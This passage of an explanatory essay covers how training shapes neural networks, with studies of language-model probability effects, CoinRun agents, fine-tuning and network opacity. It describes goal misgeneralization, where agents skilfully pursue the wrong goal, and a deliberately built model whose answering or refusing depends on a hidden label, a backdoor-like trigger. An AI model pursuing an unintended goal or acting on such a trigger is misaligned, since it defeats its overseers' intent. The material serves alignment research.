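The last factor is how common the output is in text generally. This should not matter in a task with only one right answer, such as decoding a cipher, because P(input | output) is zero for every wrong answer. But a network's estimates are never perfect, so wrong answers also get a little probability. Suppose the network estimates P(input | output) as 0.9 for the right answer, which is an odd sentence, and 0.01 for a wrong but ordinary sentence. If the ordinary sentence is a thousand times as common, it scores 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, compared with 0.9 for the right answer, and the model gives the wrong answer.

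McCoy and colleagues described their analysis as one at Marr's computational level, which concerns the problem a language model must solve. They did not claim that the model carries out this calculation. They predicted from this analysis that models should do better when the right answer is probable text, when the task is common and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable.

They tested the predictions on eleven simple tasks, at first with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. These are some of GPT-4's scores:

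| Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Count the letters in a list | 97% when the answer is 30 | 17% when the answer is 29 |
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% when the answer is a probable sentence | 13% when it is an improbable one |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% when the answer is a probable sentence | 53% when it is an improbable one |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% for the usual rules | 23% for a rare variant |
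| Encode a sentence in a cipher | 21% when the input is probable | 11% when it is improbable |

The cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People on the internet often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and hardly ever use 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. From a shift of 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

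The researchers made improbable sentences by taking sentences from a news site, replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and shuffling the order. They also asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words. It got 99.9 per cent right, so an inability to spell does not explain its trouble with ciphers.

The gap between 29 and 30 is good evidence that a model's origins matter, since nothing about counting makes 29 harder. But the results do not all depend on the training objective. A network usually does better on tasks it has practised more, whatever its objective, so the effect of common tasks is better evidence about the data than about the objective. McCoy and colleagues defined "the problem" broadly, as the training task, the distribution of examples and the architecture together, and their experiments support that broad description better than they support the objective alone. They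 left out the further training that models receive after next-word prediction, on the grounds that it was much shorter.

### What happened when models learned to reason

Since GPT-4 was tested, developers have added a stage of reinforcement learning in which models learn to work through a problem in many steps before they answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of OpenAI's o1, an early model of this type. Its accuracy on ciphers still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. For instance, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words in 100 per cent of cases and from the second letters in 99.9 per cent.

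High scores can hide a difference, so the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It also used far more hidden reasoning tokens on the unusual acronyms, although it got nearly all of them right.

McCoy and colleagues took this as support for their approach, since training for reasoning should improve performance on reasoning tasks, and the next-word prediction that o1 presumably also went through should leave traces. But appealing to both kinds of training makes the approach harder to test. If the traces had vanished, their absence could have been attributed to the reasoning training. OpenAI had not published the details of o1's training, so nobody outside the company could work out beforehand how much of each effect to expect.

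More recent models leave less room for such effects. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a letter-counting test of six models, with 3,000 answers in each condition. Accuracy was 80.3 per cent without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with a high level of reasoning. The improvement came from invented words, for which a model cannot recall the answer. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. The test was not designed to compare common answers with rare ones, so a small sensitivity to probability could remain.

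Knowing the training objective also leaves much unexplained when a model fails. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) examines how Qwen 2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, counts lists of common words. At some odd lengths, its answers were right 25 per cent of the time or less. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the length of the list from the numbers in a layer near the end of the network. The probe was right at least 85 per cent of the time at every length except 12, where it was right 75 per cent of the time. So the network often held enough information to give the right count but still gave a wrong one. An analysis of next-word prediction might suggest that errors are likely on unusual numbers, but it could not show whether the network no longer held the count or only failed to output it.

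### The coin at the end of the level

In these cases the objective at least pointed in the right direction, but experiments with a video game called CoinRun show that it can also mislead. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin at the far right. Only reaching the coin earns a reward.

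Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, until the agents reliably reached the coin. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A program that moves right and sometimes jumps, regardless of what is on the screen, got the coin in 55.50 per cent, because coins often lie on the way. Armstrong and colleagues thought the trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding obstacles. They also watched it jump repeatedly at the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind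 it.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which people give the system a goal that poorly represents what they want. The reward in CoinRun was correct, because the agent was rewarded only for collecting coins.

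Even "run to the end of the level" was too simple a description of the network, which has two outputs. The actor selects the moves. The critic estimates future reward, and the training program uses these estimates to improve the actor. The critic gave its highest values to places beside the end wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was visible. To test whether the actor was also heading for the wall, the researchers made a wall that the character could pass through. The character reached this wall 114 times and continued to the right every time. One training run had therefore produced an actor that moves right and a critic that gives high values to places beside the wall, and neither depended much on the coin.

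These findings make it possible to answer Marr's questions separately for the training and for the agent's actor:

| | Training process | Trained actor |
|---|---|---|
| What does it compute? | changes to the weights that raise the expected reward | a move for each screen, usually one that leads right and past obstacles |
| Why does that suit the task? | only coins earn reward | in the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end |
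| By what algorithm? | a reinforcement learning method called PPO, which uses the critic to improve the actor | mostly unknown, apart from the bare forward pass |
| On what hardware? | about 30 hours on a graphics processor | any computer that can run the network |

The actor's computation suits the levels it trained on, much as the fly's tracking system suits nearby flies but fails on falling leaves. Someone who knew every detail of the training, including where the coins were, could have listed "move right" as a possible outcome, but not have told from the objective that training would produce it.

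Small changes to the training data had a large effect, even though the objective stayed the same. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over the last 20 per cent of each level was enough to make agents go for coins anywhere.

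### Language models that fit the same answers differently

Language models can go wrong in the same way after fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate how favourable a review was, using training examples in which every review that mentioned ambience had a high rating. The model could fit these examples partly by checking for mentions of ambience, and its accuracy fell when the researchers reversed the pattern in the test reviews.

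Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. During training, they put an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. When they tested the model without the instruction, it answered in English but still used capitals. Adding one sentence to each example, without changing the answers, changed which of the two features the model carried over from training.

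In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a more extreme case. They put the label A or B in front of each multiple-choice question and trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, and "Bob" does the reverse. After training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

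Next they trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions labelled A, and fell from 40 per cent to zero on the same questions labelled B. Whether it answered correctly depended only on the label, so it had not lost the ability to answer them. Barzdukas and colleagues do not expect natural failures to look much like this. Their result proves that such a failure can happen, but does not indicate how often.

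### Why the objective leaves so much open

All these cases arise because a training program calculates the objective from the examples it has. Two functions that give the same output for every example get the same score, whatever formula the objective uses. In CoinRun, "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same moves in every training level. In the network with one weight, tripling the input of 2 gave 6, and so did adding four to it.

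The number of functions that fit the training data can be enormous. Suppose a network has to answer yes or no to each of the 1,024 possible strings of ten binary digits. If the training data contain the right answers for 1,000 of them, either answer is possible for each of the other 24, so 2²⁴ functions, or nearly 17 million, fit the data perfectly. The objective rules out nearly all of the 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that were possible at the start, but the remaining ones all satisfy it equally well.

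*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent's training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both lead to the same set of best strategies in every situation that training includes. The paper proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that follows the wrong objective in other situations. More testing in the same situations doesn't show which objective the agent follows. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents in two maze games scored well under every training method on levels where the real goal and a stand-in goal coincide. Only levels where the two goals differ could show which one an agent had learned.

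Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* that language models have this problem too, even though their training text covers so much. Two models can have equal error even on new text and still behave very differently. The error is an average over text as it normally occurs, so a prompt that almost never occurs has almost no effect on it, and the models can respond to that prompt differently. They may also differ in how well they learn from examples in a prompt, or in how they respond to fine-tuning. Even if the data determined every output, they would not determine the algorithm, and researchers have found different algorithms in networks trained on the same task.

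When several functions fit the training data, the rest of the training recipe or chance, such as the random starting weights, determines which one the network learns. Armstrong and colleagues added outside information to settle the choice. Their program, ACE, used unrewarded levels with moved coins to produce two rewards that both fit the training data. A person then chose between them by picking one of two pictures. After this single choice and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels.

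Without such help, the outcome can depend on details that seem unimportant. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find coloured shapes in other mazes and found that shape usually had more influence than colour.

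Brown and Young's agents were nevertheless fairly consistent in their choices. The researchers trained 108 agents, most on one object and then on another, and tested each in mazes with two objects it had never had to choose between. The training objective did not govern these choices. Yet when the researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to calculate them. A model with only a few variables also predicted many of the agents' preferences from their training histories.

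The agents' training history affected their preferences in ways that could not be read from a list of objectives. After training on a second object, agents still favoured features of the first, even those the second did not share. If both objects were the same colour, the agents came to value that colour more and learned less about the new shape than they otherwise would have. When two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could substantially change an agent's final preferences, even though it had received the same two rewards.

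## Is it enough to understand how a system was built?

Nobody could have told from the training recipe alone which goal the CoinRun agents would learn. One natural response is to study trained networks more closely. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, recommended almost the opposite. Timothy Lillicrap was a researcher at DeepMind, and Konrad Kording is the neuroscientist who had tried out his field's methods on a microprocessor. They thought that people should, for the time being, look for understanding in how a network is made. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

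1. The training recipe is short, and people understand it.
2. What a network learns comes from a complicated world, and nobody can compress it very far.
3. A meaningful understanding of something requires a compact description of it.
4. So, for now, people understand such networks best through their construction.

In support of the first premise, Lillicrap and Kording pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn what the lines do in a course, and can then change them to build networks for other tasks. But Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who felt they understood how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, even with access to every weight. A person can also know what the code does without knowing why training succeeds, and researchers still dispute how well they understand why it does.

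### What resists compression

Lillicrap and Kording explained compression with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules, ranked by importance, will never lose. No such short set of rules is known for Go. If a game of Go lasts 800 moves and each move offers 100 reasonable choices, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games. A fact that ruled out half of them would leave about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷, and it would take more than 5,300 such halvings to get down to a single game.

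But a large number of possible games is weak evidence that good play can't be described briefly. In Nim, players take turns to remove any number of counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning strategy is to write the pile sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the winning move is to take two counters from the first pile. The same rule works for piles of a million, where the number of possible games is enormous. Better evidence about Go is that people have long tried to distil the game into books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording add that the rules for playing well have a "heavy tail", meaning that after learning any small number of them, a player could still improve a lot by learning the rest.

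Their other evidence came from networks that classify images. In distillation, engineers train a small network to imitate a large one. Using this and similar methods, researchers had not easily shrunk networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. The small networks were also no easier for people to understand than the large ones. Recognising handwritten digits is a much easier task, but attempts to turn networks that do it into something readable had also failed.

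Lillicrap and Kording thought the reason was the complexity of the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No general principle implies these facts, so people have to learn them one by one. People also know roughly 30,000 kinds of object. By contrast, the reflex that turns our eyes to compensate for head movements deals with a simple part of the world, and researchers have good models of it.

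Counting weights is a crude way to measure how far a network can shrink. The *minimum description length* principle measures a model by the length of the message needed to describe the model and then the data with its help. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends this principle to neural networks, in which many settings of the weights may work equally well. The more the weights can vary without making the network perform worse, the shorter the message can be.

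The network with one weight shows why. Suppose its weight could lie anywhere between −8 and 8, and any value in an interval 0.25 wide around 3 would be good enough. The range contains 64 intervals of that width, so 6 bits are enough to identify one. If the acceptable interval were 1 wide, 4 bits would be enough. Now suppose the network has two weights and multiplies its input by both. Weights of 1 and 3 work, and so do 1.5 and 2. This network has twice as many weights, but the message only has to identify one of the many pairs that work.

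Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, also doubted that researchers had reached the limit. In one study, researchers could predict up to 95 per cent of a network's weights from the remaining 5 per cent. In another, networks with a fraction of the usual weights worked as well as full ones. Lindsay took these findings as signs that shorter, and perhaps more understandable, descriptions exist. They are weak evidence that such descriptions would be easier to understand, since 5 per cent of ten million weights is still half a million numbers.

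### Marr's two types of theory

Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, considered whether some problems might have no short solution. In his terms, a problem has a Type 1 theory if someone can give a computational theory of it separately from any algorithm. His examples included the Fourier transform and stereo vision. A problem has only a Type 2 theory if many processes solve it by acting simultaneously, and their interaction "is its own simplest description".

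His main candidate for Type 2 was predicting how a protein folds. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that moves around in a fluid until it settles into a stable shape. At any moment only a few of the possible interactions matter, but those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to leave out some interactions, so it will fail if most of them are crucial at some stage. The most promising researchers of the time simulated the chain and its surroundings in detail. DeepMind's AlphaFold networks have since learned from known proteins to predict the final shape, often very accurately, but they haven't given biologists a short theory of folding.

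A protein is hard to compress because its parts affect one another as it folds, whereas the facts about balloons are hard to compress mostly because there are so many of them. A telephone directory is also hard to compress, but it isn't mysterious, because the same short instruction explains how to find any number in it. A network might also hold a vast number of facts and still have a short explanation of how it stores and retrieves them. Lillicrap and Kording allow for something like this when they hope to understand how a brain turns incompressible data into computation. The balloon example therefore supports only part of their second premise, since it shows that the facts in a network are incompressible but not that the procedures are.

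Marr thought of the two types as the ends of a spectrum. He also warned that failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that none exists. A large program may solve a problem but hide the few decisions that matter among many minor ones. He judged most such programs of his day harshly, because he thought a program without much of a theory was interesting only if it worked, and these mostly worked badly. Trained networks work, so they meet his standard for a Type 2 solution, but his warning about undiscovered theories applies to them too. Researchers have since recovered some procedures from inside trained networks, so the failures up to 2019 do not settle the second premise.

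### The same advice for neuroscience

Lillicrap and Kording wanted neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works. They reasoned that a human being's DNA holds at most about 6 billion bits, many of them redundant, and that only some of its roughly 20,000 genes involve the brain. This is far too little information to list the brain's connections, which probably number more than a hundred trillion. The genes' contribution must therefore be much more compact than a full description of the finished brain, and experience has to supply the rest.

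Marblestone, Wayne and Kording put forward a forerunner of this idea in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016). They proposed that the brain optimises cost functions, which serve as its training objectives, and that these differ between brain regions and change as a person develops. Blake Richards, Lillicrap, Kording and many colleagues turned this into a research programme in 2019. According to *Perspective* (2019), an announcement from Zenke Lab, one of the groups involved, they urged neuroscientists to concentrate on architecture, objective functions and learning rules, the three things that engineers design in a deep network.

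The programme changes what experimenters look for. Lillicrap and Kording advise researchers who map the brain's wiring to study the large-scale anatomy and recurring circuit patterns, which genes probably specify, and to pay less attention to which individual cells are connected. They advise researchers who use light to disturb brain activity to target the signals that matter for learning.

For a brain, however, the first premise has not been established. Engineers know a network's recipe because they wrote it, but neuroscientists have to infer the brain's. One way to do this is to train networks with different recipes and check which ones end up resembling the brain. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a 2026 article, reports that in a large comparison, very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's responses to images almost equally well. This makes it hard to infer the right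 recipe from a good match. Experiments that follow learning as it happens may distinguish the candidates better.

### Names for what stays hidden

The philosophical discussion of opaque computations began with Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. He called a process opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know everything about it that is relevant to knowledge. On this definition, a process may be opaque to one person but not to another, and it can stop being opaque. Humphreys also connected opacity to Marr's idea of a Type 2 theory. According to Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, he thought that the steps of some opaque computations interact in the way such a theory describes.

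Creel divides transparency, the opposite of opacity, into three kinds:

- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm a program carries out.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

Having one kind of transparency does not guarantee the others. Cosmologists knew what two widely used software packages were supposed to calculate, but they found errors in the code only when they compared the results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried to high altitude by a balloon, and reading the code will not reveal that. Creel drew on Marr's levels, comparing functional transparency to his middle level and run transparency to his hardware level. None of the three kinds corresponds to a computational theory,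 so someone could have them all and still not know why the computation suits its task.

Creel also notes that a machine learning system has at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. Other philosophers have made this difference central. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes Florian Boge's distinction between opacity about *how* a network learns and opacity about *what* it learns. The second kind includes not knowing which features of the data a network relies on. One of Boge's examples is a network that sorted simulated particle collisions. It did nearly as well with basic measurements alone as when it also received quantities that physicists had derived from them. The network had apparently found an equivalent of those quantities, but its success did not show what form that equivalent took.

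Anders Søgaard makes a similar distinction, which Hatherley (2025) applies to medicine in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. A network has *training opacity* if experts who inspect it cannot say how its weights resulted from the training data. It has *inference opacity* if they cannot say why it gives a particular output for a particular input. Søgaard argues that a large enough simple classifier can have inference opacity without training opacity. For example, a spam filter might store how often each of a million words occurs in unwanted messages. Each number is easy to explain because it comes from counting, but nobody could keep track of how thousands of them combine to classify a long message as spam.

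Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, hold that training is transparent but the trained network is opaque. They mean the training procedure, so their view is compatible with Søgaard's claim that training can also be opaque, which is about the history of the individual weights.

Training history matters even in a tiny network. Take one with a single weight w that starts at 0, and two examples that both have input 1 but have desired outputs of 2 and 4. Let η be 0.25, so that each step of gradient descent moves w halfway to the desired output. If the example with output 2 comes first, w goes to 1 and then to 2.5. If the example with output 4 comes first, w goes to 2 and stays there. We know the rule in both cases, but to explain why w ended at 2.5, we also need to know the order of the examples. With millions of weights and examples, nobody can follow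 the history, however well they know the rule.

### Does understanding have to be compact?

The third premise has some philosophical support. According to *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Daniel Wilkenfeld holds that people understand something better if they can work out more about it from less memorised information. For example, someone who can add doesn't need to memorise the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly thinks that a network that compresses text very well must have extracted the rules of the reality the text describes.

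*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) objects that a shorter representation is not always a better understanding. Finding a more economical way to represent what the astronomer Tycho Brahe already understood about the heavens would not advance understanding of them. Similarly, a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but harder to read. Johannes Kepler's ellipses did more than shorten Brahe's records, because astronomers could use them to work out where a planet would be on nights when nobody had observed it. Lillicrap and Kording need only the weaker claim that understanding requires compactness, and they agree that a small network may be as unreadable as a large one.

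But the weaker claim also gives a reason to doubt the first premise. A training recipe includes data, and Lindsay describes the dataset as an undeniably non-compact part of deep learning. The same code can produce very different networks from different data, so someone who knows only the code can say very little about what a particular trained network will do. An engineer who also had the million photographs and a record of the random choices made in training could rebuild the network, but nobody can keep a million photographs in mind.

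Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that people cannot grasp the data as a whole. They divide a system into compact principles and incompressible data, and claim to understand the principles and how these generate a network. Their position is consistent, but it gives them an understanding of a family of networks, not of any particular network in it. If understanding requires compactness, the part of the recipe that distinguishes one network from another is as hard to understand as the weights.

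A compact description might also be useful even if it leaves out nearly everything. Heat, Marr's favourite comparison, is an example. Physicists know that heating a sealed tank of gas from 300 to 330 kelvin will raise its pressure by about 10 per cent. Many neuroscientists hope for a similar description of the brain, somewhere between single cells and behaviour.

Lillicrap and Kording had anticipated this. They accept that a rough model may help predict something like eye movements, but think the comparison with a gas fails for harder tasks. The molecules of a gas are interchangeable and keep no trace of their distant past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. They conclude that no compact model could perform a task such as recognising objects, because it would have to leave out too much of what the animal has learned about the world.

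That is probably true, but an explanation does not have to perform the task it explains. Lindsay reports that typical image classifiers rely too much on texture and too little on shape. That statement could not recognise a cat, but it helps explain some of the networks' mistakes, and it predicts that many of them would take a cat-shaped patch of elephant skin for an elephant. It also gave researchers a way to change the networks' behaviour. When they trained a network on pictures that kept the shapes but varied the textures, it relied less on texture.

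Marr warned about such summaries in his paper. Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if they differ in certain simple statistics of brightness. The theory was clean and fitted much of the data, but Julesz found textures that differ in these statistics and still look the same. Marr preferred a messier account with many separate grouping processes, and cautioned that a theory may often predict correctly even though the true explanation is quite different. The sentence about texture has the same limitation, because it describes a tendency that many different procedures inside a network could produce.

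### Building a system and explaining it

Bakers made sourdough for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast and bacteria make it rise. They could teach others to make it, and they knew that dough rises faster in a warm room. This knowledge let them change the result in predictable ways, but it did not explain what was happening in the dough. Poggio makes a similar point when he remarks that parents are not experts on vision.

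Lillicrap and Kording do not rely on reproduction alone. They say that someone who knows the recipe can also make interesting predictions and interventions, and that someone who receives a trained image classifier without knowing about training can do little with it beyond its original task. Both claims are plausible, but they concern the making of new networks. People also ask questions about the network they already have:

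| Question | What the training recipe offers | What the learned content offers |
|---|---|---|
| How can we build another system with this skill? | a method that works | little, unless we can write the weights directly |
| What would more or different data change? | a good idea of what to try | signs of what the network has failed to learn |
| Why did it give this output? | general tendencies | the reasons in this case |
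| What will it do with an unfamiliar input? | a range of possibilities | which of them the network has learned |
| Why does the new version answer differently? | what changed in the training | what changed in the network |

The entries in the last column assume that people can make sense of the learned content, which Lillicrap and Kording doubt. Their doubt is a reason to expect few answers in that column for now, but the middle column still doesn't answer the same questions. Marr noted that "take the opponent's king" defines the goal of chess but hardly describes the computation adequately. A training objective is similarly inadequate for explaining why a trained network chose a particular move.

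Hatherley raises the question in the bottom row. A doctor enters the same details for two patients, one before a software update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The developers may be able to list the new training data, but the doctor still would not know from this which diagnosis to believe. Hatherley calls this *update opacity*, and points out that a method that explains only the current version would not remove it.

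Sometimes people need no explanation of either the training or the network. Duede and Davey compare two ways of checking a mathematical claim about colouring maps. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a program to work through 1,834 cases, far too much for a person to check by hand. They knew what the program was doing at every point, so Duede and Davey regard it as carrying out the mathematicians' own reasoning. If a network had instead learned to classify such cases and had never yet made a mistake, Duede and Davey think its output alone would not give mathematicians the same kind of knowledge, because nobody would know what procedure it followed. But if an opaque network writes a proof and a transparent program checks it, mathematicians can know that the result is true.

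Few tasks outside mathematics have such a strict test, though other checks may be good enough. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can use opaque networks to make images of black holes, provided they check the results with other, independent methods. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that philosophers have been too pessimistic about science with opaque networks. Opacity matters less if scientists use a network's output only to decide what to investigate next, because the later investigation supplies the evidence. These arguments reduce the need to explain trained networks, but they are less helpful when an input is unlike any that people have checked, such as a CoinRun level with the coin in a new place.

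Lillicrap and Kording set a demanding test for understanding a trained network. They imagine a language, somewhere between the training code and the weights, that would describe how a network works. If it were good enough, engineers could use it to write a powerful image classifier directly, without training. This test resembles the one Marr set for physiologists, and anyone who passed it would surely understand the network. But people can understand a good deal about a trained network without such a language, as the example of texture shows.

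Lillicrap and Kording thought people might eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, since many things seemed impossible until someone did them. If understanding one is impossible, they wanted researchers to look for a proof. They also considered that a future artificial intelligence might understand such a network even if humans can't. A brain could even be easier to understand than an artificial network in some respects, for instance if its parts are more clearly separated. But researchers have all the information about an artificial network and can run any experiment on it, so they suggested starting with artificial networks.

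## How well is the training process itself understood?

Lillicrap and Kording's first premise was that people understand the training recipe. But someone can know every line of a program without knowing what will happen when it runs. For example, the network with one weight had to turn an input of 2 into an output of 6, and gradient descent with η = 0.05 brought its weight w towards 3. Each step multiplied the distance from 3 by 1 − 8η, which is 0.6. With η = 0.3, the multiplier is −1.4, so a weight that starts at 1 jumps to 5.8, then to −0.92, and swings further from 3 with every step. Training fails when η is above 0.25, but this limit isn't written in the code, and one has to work it out from how each step affects the next.

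Nobody can do the same algebra for a large network. Imbue, an AI company that works on the theory of training, acknowledges in its 2026 announcement *Learning mechanics* that engineers still rely largely on intuition, folklore, and trial and error.

### The case that learning is opaque

Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that the learning process is opaque even to people who have full access to it. Søgaard's training opacity concerned individual weights, but their "learning opacity" also covers broader facts about training, such as its speed and whether it converges. They trace this opacity to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems: sensitivity to the starting point, feedback, and dependence on the surroundings.

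They illustrate sensitivity with the logistic map, a formula that biologists use to model populations. In one version, a population x, measured as a fraction of its maximum, becomes 4x(1 − x) in the next generation. After ten generations, a population that starts at 0.51 reaches 0.53, while one that starts at 0.52 reaches 0.996.

A program draws a neural network's starting weights at random, and the range it draws from matters more than the exact values. Stein and Raidl cite a 2015 experiment in which a network learned with one range and failed to learn with another. In a 2010 study, the choice of range changed the error on new examples by up to about 12 percentage points. The range matters partly because of saturation. Many networks of that time passed each unit's total input through the tanh curve, which is steep near zero and almost flat beyond about 3. If the starting weights are too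 large, many units begin on the flat part, where changing a weight hardly affects the output. Gradient descent then takes tiny steps, and training may stall.

Feedback arises because gradient descent uses the current values of all the weights to calculate each weight's step. Every step therefore affects the steps that follow. Stein and Raidl compare this to predators and prey. The number of prey limits how often a predator hunts successfully, and each successful hunt reduces the number of prey. Loops like this often prevent scientists from finding a formula for how the parts of a system will change, so researchers who study training run experiments and generalise from the results. Stein and Raidl mention known weaknesses of this approach: the experiments are often biased towards what the researchers hope to show, key concepts are vague, and other teams have failed to reproduce some findings.

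A network's environment during training is its data. In a 2009 experiment, a network learned to distinguish rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Its accuracy on new shapes depended on whether it had first been trained on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and for how long. In another study, Koh and Liang altered a single training image so slightly that people could not see the change, yet the retrained network gave different answers for 16 of 30 test images. They designed the alteration to have this effect, so the result doesn't show how often such effects occur by accident. But an expert could not have predicted the effect by looking through the training images.

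### Does it follow that some opacity is permanent?

Stein and Raidl point out that these properties are fundamental to how networks learn, and that removing them would produce a different kind of learning. They conclude that some opacity may be unavoidable.

This does not follow, because people can understand a process without removing whatever makes it complicated. The logistic map is an example. The version above has an exact solution, xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ · arcsin √x₀). The angle doubles in every generation, so after ten generations any difference between two starting angles is 1,024 times as large. The formula explains the map's sensitivity without reducing it. Biologists could not forecast a real population this way, because they cannot measure its starting size exactly. As Stein and Raidl acknowledge, researchers who train networks don't have that problem, since the computer stores every starting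 weight.

Stein and Raidl's example of starting weights also shows that understanding can improve. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs, each either 1 or −1, and draws its weights at random with a typical size of 1. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel, leaving a total of typically about √100, or 10, which is far out on the flat part of the tanh curve. Weights with a typical size of 0.1 bring the total down to about 1. The starting weights should shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. Engineers have known this rule since the 1990s, but Stein and Raidl are right that people still find many settings by guessing.

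Stein and Raidl's conclusion is more plausible for individual weights. Nobody is likely to find a usable formula for how each of a billion weights changes during training. But they also suggest that researchers might make progress by studying networks at a coarser grain, as scientists do with other complex systems. Experiments are needed to test whether coarse quantities follow simple rules, and the results for some of these quantities are encouraging.

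### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such rules exist. They write that the main obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*", because researchers can inspect the architecture, data, objective and learning rule, and can record every weight at every step. Much of their disagreement with Stein and Raidl is verbal, since Stein and Raidl also deny that the trouble is a lack of access and blame complexity for the opacity. Simon and colleagues also agree that theories which track individual weights in practical systems seem "all but hopeless". The two papers differ in substance over how much regularity lies beneath the complexity.

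Simon and colleagues call the emerging theory "learning mechanics", after the branches of physics that study motion. It deals mostly with averages and totals over many weights and examples. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, laws that hold for real networks, and rules for choosing settings such as the learning rate η.

*Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a response by a researcher in the field, points out that discovery in deep learning runs in almost the reverse order from physics. Physicists usually found special cases, such as Newton's laws, before the more general law, such as relativity. Deep learning researchers have known the basic law from the start, because they chose it, and are looking for the regularities that result.

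### A network whose learning can be calculated

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) analyses one of the networks that have an exact solution. The network is linear, meaning each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total unchanged. It has two layers of weights, one from the inputs to the hidden units and one from the hidden units to the outputs.

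Suppose a network of this kind has to predict what two customers buy each week. Ann buys 2.5 kg of apples and 1.5 kg of pears, and Ben buys 1.5 kg of apples and 2.5 kg of pears. The network has one input for each customer, which is 1 for that customer and 0 for the other, and one output for each fruit.

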